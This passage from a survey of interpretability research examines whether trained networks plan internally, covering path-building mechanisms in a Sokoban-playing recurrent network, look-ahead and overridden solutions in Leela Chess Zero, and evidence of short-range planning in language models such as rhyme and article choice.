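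The network had also learned to use harmless moves to gain more time to compute, which got around the limit set by its fixed number of layers. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments.

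### How the network builds a path

The probes showed that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of that question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights. They found that individual channels already contain the plan, so probes were unnecessary. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store future movements of boxes or the player this way, and the researchers call them path channels.

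The network builds its paths with kernels, small patterns of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start a path at each. Others extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7. The finished plan needs a high number in the "box right" channel on squares 1 to 6. If each round adds one square at each end, the paths meet after three rounds, with the forward path covering squares 1, 2 and 3 and the backward path covering 6, 5 and 4. A path growing from only one end would need six rounds.

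Separate kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. Paths don't run through walls or other obstacles because these put negative numbers into the path channels.

The negative numbers also remove paths that lead nowhere. The kernels that extend a path can carry a negative number back along it, weakening the path square by square until another route can replace it. In one level, a path growing backwards from a target went up, turned and hit a wall. The negative number spread back to the last fork, and the path then grew in the other direction and reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the number at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring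 part of the path from fading 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% of the time in channels for moves within about ten steps, where other mechanisms also remove paths.

When two good routes leave the same square, the channels for the different directions suppress each other, so a small lead quickly grows until only one direction remains. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The channels for distant moves don't compete in this way, so the network can store a plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

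Finally, the network copies the box routes into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. Other channels pick out the next move.

### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on its path channels by erasing the information those channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute their contents from the current board, but it lost any plan it had stored there. Erasing the path channels lowered its success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

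The researchers also edited channels to make the player choose a different move. This worked 99.7% of the time in the channels that hold the final choice, which is unsurprising and provides little evidence of planning. The 86.3% success rate for the box-movement channels is more informative, because those channels hold the routes from which the network derives its moves. The rate for the player-movement channels was 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

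Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. So the mechanism is not an accident of one training run, although all five networks had the same design and learned the same game.

The explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

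### Whether the network searches

The procedure resembles breadth-first search in a maze, except that it starts from both ends and each mark records a direction. The extension kernels also encode where a push will move a box, which is part of a world model. In this network, researchers can identify the weights that use this information to build a plan, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem shows only that a capable agent's choices contain such information.

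In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing several plans. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, and the extra time the network needed on a level did not track the number of positions that A* had to examine. The 2025 paper describes the procedure as bidirectional search and treats the strength of a path's activity as a rough measure of its value.

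These descriptions are compatible if the network compares paths locally. It keeps several partial paths active, and these compete square by square, so it does some search in Vendrov's sense, though much less than a program that scores thousands of complete routes. Its preference for straight lines is a heuristic built into the search.

### Whether it has an objective that could be exchanged

The forum post *Pacing outside the box* presented the replicated network as a mesa-optimizer, and in 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the network is proof that such systems exist. As evidence, they showed that its criterion for choosing paths differs from the training reward, which penalises every step and is therefore higher for shorter solutions. They gave the network two unfinished paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. It completed both but kept the longer one. When the longer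 path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it kept the shorter one. The network seems to select whichever path connects first. Shorter paths normally connect first, so the difference rarely affects its play.

This shows that the network's criterion differs from the reward, but it doesn't show that the network stores an objective separately from the procedure for achieving it. The network tends to choose short paths because of how fast paths grow. It tends to bring boxes to targets because of the kernels that start paths at targets and the signals that stop paths there. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and nobody has found one in this network that could be removed and replaced.

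The network adapts when someone moves the targets on the board, but a maze table also adapts when someone changes the goal cell. The successful edits by Bush and colleagues changed the route to a target, not the aim of reaching it. In the 2024 study, edits based on a probe for the next target had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time on average. This failure is weak evidence, since the probe may have missed the part that matters. Still, no experiment has given the network a new kind of aim, such as keeping boxes away from targets, and shown that it plans competently for it. So far the network plans for one task and lacks the retargetable search that Wentworth expects.

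### How far the result extends

The network's layout suits Sokoban unusually well. Every square has its own place in the activations, a push affects only nearby squares, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path. Recurrence alone was not enough. When Guez and colleagues used a recurrent network without the grid layout, it solved only 74% of levels, and a network of this type gained nothing from extra time.

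However, recurrence may not be necessary for planning. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban. They also report preliminary evidence of it in a recurrent network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Both games are played on a grid, and the researchers say it is unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

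Even within Sokoban, the learned procedure has limits. To test the network on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final part, which accepts only 10×10 boards, with probes that read the next move. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were both wider and taller. Many of these levels also had more boxes than the training levels.

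The 2025 paper traces some of these failures to paths that fade as they grow. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let the network solve a 40×40 version of a level it could previously solve only at 20×20. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The fix is good evidence that the researchers understand the mechanism. It also shows that training made the paths only about as durable as small boards required.

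The result shows that reinforcement learning can build a planner inside a network that was given neither a world model nor a search procedure. It is much weaker evidence about networks that lack a map of their problem or can't run their layers repeatedly. Leela's chess networks, for example, have a board but can't rerun their layers before a move.

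## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Without its tree search, Leela Chess Zero chooses each move in a single forward pass through its network's 15 layers, and it still plays strongly. Three studies have examined whether the network computes later moves during that pass.

### The network and its training

Leela's network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares. Each position holds 768 numbers, which at first describe mainly what stands on that square. Information passes between squares through attention heads, 24 in each layer. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square receives from every other square. Dozens of heads have weights that match how a particular piece moves. In a "knight head", for example, a square receives information mostly from squares a knight's move away.

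After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using only the activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. It then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learned from self-play games. Training adjusted it to predict the share of the tree search's visits that went to each move.

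### A future move that affects the present one

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play. They count every turn by either player as a move, so the third move is the solver's second. In one puzzle, a white knight moves from f4 to g6, giving check. Black has to take it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. The knight's move also cleared the fourth rank, so the rook on d4 can move to h4 and give checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of this rook move.

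The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles. They dropped those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve those. They also dropped those that the main network got wrong, because it might have been considering some other line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small change to the board that greatly altered the main network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the main network on the original board, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed board, a method called activation patching. They measured how this changed the log odds of the correct first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives that move.

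In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched each of the other squares, except the changed square and the one where the first move lands, and the largest of these effects in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, which suggests that information about the later move had reached that square by then.

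One head in layer 12 seems to carry much of this information. The researchers set to zero the weight in this head that lets the first move's square receive information from the third move's square. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, even though the network computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

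The network also seems to use the consequences of the third move. When a rook made that move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information from its landing square, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's move, but those heads could no longer compute what the rook would attack. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the same information in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

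Finally, a probe given the square of the first move could identify the square of the third with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on an untrained copy of the network reached only 15%. The 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. The opponent replied on the square of the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the opponent replied elsewhere.

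These results are good evidence of look-ahead, because the network represents a likely future move and its present choice depends on that representation. A network that follows one promising line to checkmate looks ahead, but it searches in Vendrov's sense only if it also compares that line with others. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines in this way, and they could not describe its full procedure.

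### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move is weaker. Probes identified its square with low accuracy, though higher than on an untrained network. Cruz thinks seven moves is close to the network's limit.

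The effect depended strongly on the pattern of captures. It was large when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved and the fifth move went to a different square. It almost disappeared when the fifth move went to the square the opponent had just moved to. Cruz found a similar contrast for the third move. The same head in layer 12 also seemed to carry information back from the fifth move. He concluded that the network applies general mechanisms at several points in a line.

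A mechanism that works at several depths is more useful than a separate rule for each depth. But a search written by a programmer would follow a line whether or not it contained a particular pattern of captures. The network may instead have learned to recognise a common type of combination, in which a sacrifice on one square prepares an attack on another. Cruz acknowledges that he can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching with his methods.

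To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. For example, if a knight sacrifice and a queen sacrifice both win, patching the square of the third move in the knight sacrifice line would make the network more likely to choose the queen sacrifice.

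Since the two first moves share nearly all the probability, anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. The experiment therefore indicates that the network looks ahead along both lines and that both affect its choice, but it doesn't show that the network calculates a value for each line and picks the line with the higher value. This is at most a small amount of search in Vendrov's sense. Cruz chose the puzzles because the network was undecided, so the result doesn't show how many lines it considers when one move looks clearly best.

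### Solutions that disappear before the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network often doesn't play the winning moves it finds. They used a version of the logit lens that switches off what later layers would add and passes an earlier layer's activations straight to the part of the network that scores moves. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

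In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the first layer gives the highest probability to a queen check, and several middle layers give it to a rook move that attacks the black queen. The sacrifice becomes the most probable move only at layer 9 (of layers 0 to 14), with a probability of 15%. Its probability reaches 53% at layer 12 and 71% in the output.

In other puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the output doesn't. With the filters from the 2024 study, the revised version of their paper counts 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. To be classed as forgotten, a puzzle also had to be one the network could finish, meaning that the network gave each of the solver's remaining moves a probability above 50% when shown the later positions in the line.

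In one puzzle, for example, the player to move can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the network retreats the queen to c8.

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The network's other output estimates a 99.8% chance of winning for the position after the capture and a 98.9% chance of losing for the position after the retreat. In 97.0% of all forgotten puzzles, this output rates the correct move above the one the network chooses. A program that looked one move ahead and compared these estimates, as the chess program of Ruoss and colleagues does, would therefore solve nearly all of these puzzles.

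The capture on f1 already has a probability of 46% after the first layer, too early for look-ahead to explain it. Early layers often favour captures, so they can favour the correct move by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the 2024 tests on the forgotten puzzles to see whether look-ahead also supported the correct moves. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, removing the single weight in layer 12 reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

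Look-ahead seems to work much as usual in these puzzles, although it may not be the only support for the correct move. The researchers also removed that weight in forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and where the correct move still led at layer 13. The correct move lost its lead in only 29.9% of them, so other heads or simpler heuristics must have kept it ahead in the rest.

### Whether caution causes the override

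The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change hand-written measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and the threats each side faces. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

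To test whether this preference causes the override, they calculated which change to the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They then added that change at layer 13, just before the output. This intervention, called steering, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the steered network solved an additional 519 and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

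Steering is therefore good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so it does more than restore solutions from earlier layers. Sacrifices and forcing moves are often correct in puzzles, so a push towards aggression should help even when the network hasn't calculated the line. The researchers haven't traced how the network implements its preference for safety, and they ran the steering experiments on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

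Further look-ahead is unlikely to explain why the last layer drops correct moves, because the puzzle solutions are sound and looking further should reveal no problem with them. The network still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles after the last layer's attention step, the final point at which squares exchange information. The remaining step processes each square separately, so it is poorly suited to extending a line of play.

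A faulty training target doesn't explain the override either. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have had to predict the solution to get a low loss. But they probably never did, and caution is usually sensible in ordinary games. Overall, the last layer greatly improves the network's play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the rating rose from 1670 at layer 13 to 2268 for the full network.

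### What the findings mean for each side

The results weaken a common argument from chess against the need for learned search. A network that plays well without tree search may still look ahead internally, so its strength doesn't show that stored heuristics are enough. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network Ruoss and colleagues trained, which is similar to Leela's in design and strength, may also have learned to look ahead.

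But look-ahead is only one influence on the moves Leela's network chooses. Learned preferences also affect the choice, and they can outweigh look-ahead even when the line is a short forced mate. With enough tree search, the complete Leela program corrects these mistakes and solves the forgotten puzzles, though it needs more search than it would if it used the move probabilities from layer 13. This fits Vendrov and Shah's view that a trained network relies more on heuristics than on search.

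None of the studies shows general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. The researchers changed which winning line the network followed, or how cautiously it played, but did not give it a new goal.

The forgotten puzzles also show that researchers can't always predict a network's move after finding a planning mechanism in it. Someone who knew only about the head in layer 12 would expect the network to capture on f1. It retreats to c8 instead, a move that on its own would suggest the network had missed the mate. To predict the move, a researcher would need to know how strongly each influence counts in that position, and no one can yet calculate this from the weights.

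Look-ahead is easier to study in chess because each square has its own place in the network and each puzzle has a known solution. In a language model, researchers have no squares to help them find where a future step might be stored, and many continuations can be equally good.

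## Planning ahead inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it could choose a later word in advance and write towards it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of this, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word makes sense there.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the Anthropic team suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful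 habit" instead.

The team found these representations with transcoders. In each layer of a transformer, attention is followed by a step that processes each position separately. The numbers inside that step are hard to interpret because each may respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the step's output using a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any input. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept. Researchers identify the concept from the texts that activate the feature most and the words it makes more likely. They calculate how strongly each feature increases the activation of others, trace these effects from the prompt to the output, and test their account by switching features off or turning them up.

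The important part of the result is that Claude changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. "Habit" would make little sense after "like a starving", so a model that picked its rhyme only at the end of the line would have had trouble when it could no longer use "rabbit".

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, based a definition of latent planning on this kind of result. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and that representation causes the model both to produce the word (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning).

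A probe that can predict a future word from a model's activations does not establish that the model plans or searches. If a model is writing the even numbers in order, a probe could predict the number ten places ahead, even though the model only has to add two at each step. Probes also pick up information that a network doesn't use.

A representation can also meet the first condition without meeting the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the model didn't work back from "Austin" to choose "is".

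A model could meet both conditions without comparing alternatives, for example by taking the first rhyme it found and writing towards it. This kind of latent planning is therefore a form of look-ahead, but it may not involve search in Vendrov's sense.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Predicting the next word well sometimes requires information about later ones. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) write the probability of the next word *x*, given the text so far *I*, as a sum over all possible responses *s*:

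*P*(*x* | *I*) = Σₛ *P*(*x* | *s*) *P*(*s* | *I*)

For example, if the next noun after "Someone who handles financial records is" will be "accountant" with a probability of 60%, "auditor" with 25% and "bookkeeper" with 15%, then the article "an" should have a probability of 85%. A model that predicts this well needs some information about the noun before it writes the article.

But a model can do fairly well without that information. Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice of article on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, and 353 of them called for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time.

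Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models, whose weights anyone can download, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights (0.6B to 14B). All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Where "an" was correct, the 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote it, the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and only the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time.

A related task shows that the small models didn't fail for lack of knowledge. After reading that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, a model has to continue "Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. Small models wrote "are" and then gave the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

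In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and raised other features that promoted "an". Switching off the features for the coming noun made correct uses of "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the noun features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying them also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so those models had the beginnings of the same mechanism. When they failed, far fewer of the relevant features were active than when they succeeded. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

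The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all others fixed. The effect on "an" became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

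The mechanism doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, no model in the family chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features representing the coming noun. They suggest that models acquire planning piecemeal, in the cases where it reduces the training loss most. That makes it more like a collection of learned skills, each covering the next word or two, than a general planner.

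### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Rhymes require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete couplets, and the 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its features suggest a simple procedure in which the model begins the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect the last few words of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copies the rhyme sound and picks a word that matches it. When the researchers amplified these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual.

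The researchers then tested both conditions. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for that line's rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that they normally rhyme only about 60% of the time. These features therefore meet the forward condition.

To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from the lines that the models had written under this steering. If the models had been preparing for the new rhyme, these lines should have led to it more easily than lines written without steering. But with steering still on, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often from both kinds of line. Steering changed the words in the middle of the line more than random variation would, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

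The models showed some hints of planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Amplifying features of this kind while the models continued children's stories sometimes produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it.

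In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion weights, to find where in the text the models hold the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the final word of the second line much better than probes at the words that followed. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average, and in ordinary text probes couldn't predict a token that far ahead any better than word frequencies could. The line break's advantage grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B.

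Activation patching gave very different results. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of copying activations from every layer at one position.

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
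|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Copying a single layer there redirected 63% of its rhymes. Probes found the same information in the larger of the other models, but all of the others relied on the rhyme word itself. This fits the procedure that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. It also illustrates their point about decoding, because probe results alone would have suggested that the largest Qwen and Llama models planned at the line break too.

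In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing any single head's output had no measurable effect, but replacing all five redirected 46% of the rhymes. A stricter test that changed only the information these heads take from the rhyme word redirected 57%, which is nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer.

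These figures come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each, and the 63% rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally uses this information while it writes, or whether the information has an effect only when researchers insert it. Even if the model does use the information, it may store only a sound at the line break and choose the word later. The patching experiment counted rhymes and didn't test whether the rest of the line prepared for a particular word, so it is evidence of forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but not of backward planning.

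Ma and Rui report that Maar and colleagues used steering to reach a similar conclusion in *What's the Plan?* (2026), finding that most open models of up to 30 billion weights store the rhyme at the last word of the first line. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word. The circuit combined features for the sound with features for compulsion, which "had to grab" probably activated. Gemma-2-2B therefore improvised the rhyme, so a good rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it.

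### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in short Python programs, where an early choice can commit the program to one method. To pass their test, a feature must promote a token that appears later in the program. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between the two, and remove the later token from the output.

The researchers applied the test to 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the test was inconclusive for the other 36. In one task, the model had to write a program that sorted pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature for the "1" it would need eight tokens later was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the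 model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the pairs incorrectly.

This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Changing the next token usually changes the tokens after it, whether or not the original tokens were part of a plan. A feature for "1" might also represent the instruction to use the second element, in which case suppressing it would remove information about the task, not a plan.

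Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. The model had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers, and a language model's activations at one word can't depend on later words, so the feature at "find" can't have been a plan for this formula.

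The comparison with the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, is more informative. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. For tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They concluded that training on instructions improves the choice of target but doesn't create planning.

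### Looking further ahead

Some researchers have looked for plans covering a whole sentence, paragraph or argument, mostly with probes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues used a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict features of its response, and counted this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one version of the experiment, giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, probes predicted the animal fairly well before the model started writing.

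Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal were stored there, the model should have written the other story's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The probe may have been picking up clues in the setting. If a story begins at a pond, for example, a probe can predict a frog even if the model hasn't chosen an animal.

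The models might still spread the choice over several earlier tokens, which this experiment would not have detected. But the words before the animal showed little sign of preparation either. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, and those adjectives would suit many animals.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph of a text from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the preceding paragraph break. In one method, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and had it generate text. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which another program turned back into text. On a scale of similarity to the real next paragraph, the first method scored 0.43 and the second 0.55. For comparison, a copy given the first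 five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and one given nothing scored 0.20.

The activations at the break therefore carried roughly as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens would. The linear map produced text on a related subject in 76% of cases, but it matched the original in moderate detail in only 3%. Matching the subject is weak evidence of a plan, since a model that has been writing about volcanoes can represent that topic without having planned any of the next paragraph.

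To separate these possibilities, Pochinkov and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for two paragraphs on unrelated topics and measured how closely the text recovered at each point resembled the second paragraph. Averaged over 20 topic pairs, the similarity was 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to have retrieved the second topic only when it needed it, much as most of the open models did with the rhyme. The researchers left open how much the recovered information affects what the model writes.

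In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a chain of thought is already present in the activations when the model begins to write it. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7B model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on their 12 tasks. One task was to decide whether a given digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. Probes on the 7B model's activations assigned the correct answer a probability of 51%, about chance, just before the model counted the last digit, and 97% just after. The results for Qwen3-32B were almost the same.

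Parity is a demanding test of foresight, since the last digit can still reverse the answer. Even without representing the answer, the model may have represented the procedure of counting each digit and reporting the result. Similarly, a person about to multiply two long numbers knows to go column by column and carry the tens before knowing the product.

Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the words of the chain of thought and its total length. For the 7B model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. Length predictions worked for parity, but probably because a longer list takes longer to count. They were unreliable on a task of following arrows from point to point, where input length does not indicate how long the chain of thought will be.

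On questions of knowledge and common sense, probes could often read a likely answer from the first few tokens. These early answers were less accurate than the ones the model gave when told to answer immediately, so they seem to reflect a first impression rather than hidden reasoning. Xu and colleagues still made use of them by having Qwen3-32B skip its chain of thought when the early answer was confident. The model skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, and accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

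All of this evidence comes from probes, so it has the same weakness as the work by Dong and colleagues. Failing to find a plan does not prove that none exists, because a probe can miss information that a model stores in an unfamiliar form or spreads over many tokens.

Yan and colleagues suggest that plans look so short because a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model, which starts with a plan based on its general expectations and revises it as its own text accumulates. They had two models of 7 to 8 billion weights write 60 guesses in a row at people's heights. The activations predicted nearby guesses better than distant ones, and predictions eight tokens ahead improved greatly as the list grew.

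However, the models always generated their most probable token. This often makes a model repeat itself, and a repetitive list is easy to predict without a plan. The researchers also fitted thousands of activations to only 69 lists, so the fit may look better than it would on new lists. Their explanation could be right, but the experiment can't distinguish a firmer plan from a more regular sequence.

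### How far the results apply to larger models

Larger models generally do better on these tests, but size isn't enough by itself. Llama-3 70B doesn't use the rhyme at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Ma and Rui don't know what in Gemma's design or training explains the difference.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because it is demanding and they first learn simpler ways to reduce the loss. Ordinary training may also weaken the training signal for planning, as it did with the star graph. A model that wrongly predicts "a" in ordinary training is still shown the correct "an" before it predicts "accountant". In reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself, it must continue from the wrong article. This might favour planning, but the 7B model that Xu and colleagues trained this way still had a short planning horizon.

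None of these studies examined the strongest models of 2026. Apart from the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used open models of at most 70 billion weights, and most of the experiments that intervened on activations tested the choice of a single word or symbol. The studies are good evidence that language models can plan a word or two ahead and, in at least one model, a line of verse, but weak evidence about whether a leading model plans an argument or a large program before writing it. Researchers could try the same interventions on leading models, but training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and few exist for large open models.

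### What would show that a model compares plans

The carrot couplet is the most suggestive case, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time and one replaced the other. The experiment comes close to very small-scale search in Wentworth's sense, because the model wrote a suitable line for a different target. To demonstrate search in Vendrov's sense, researchers would have to show that the model evaluated both words and chose the better one.

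A simpler explanation is that the word "carrot" makes "rabbit" more likely, and "had to" makes "habit" more likely. The model may follow whichever association is stronger, and fall back on the other when researchers suppress the stronger one. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which used the wrong one of its two formulas, may have done the same.

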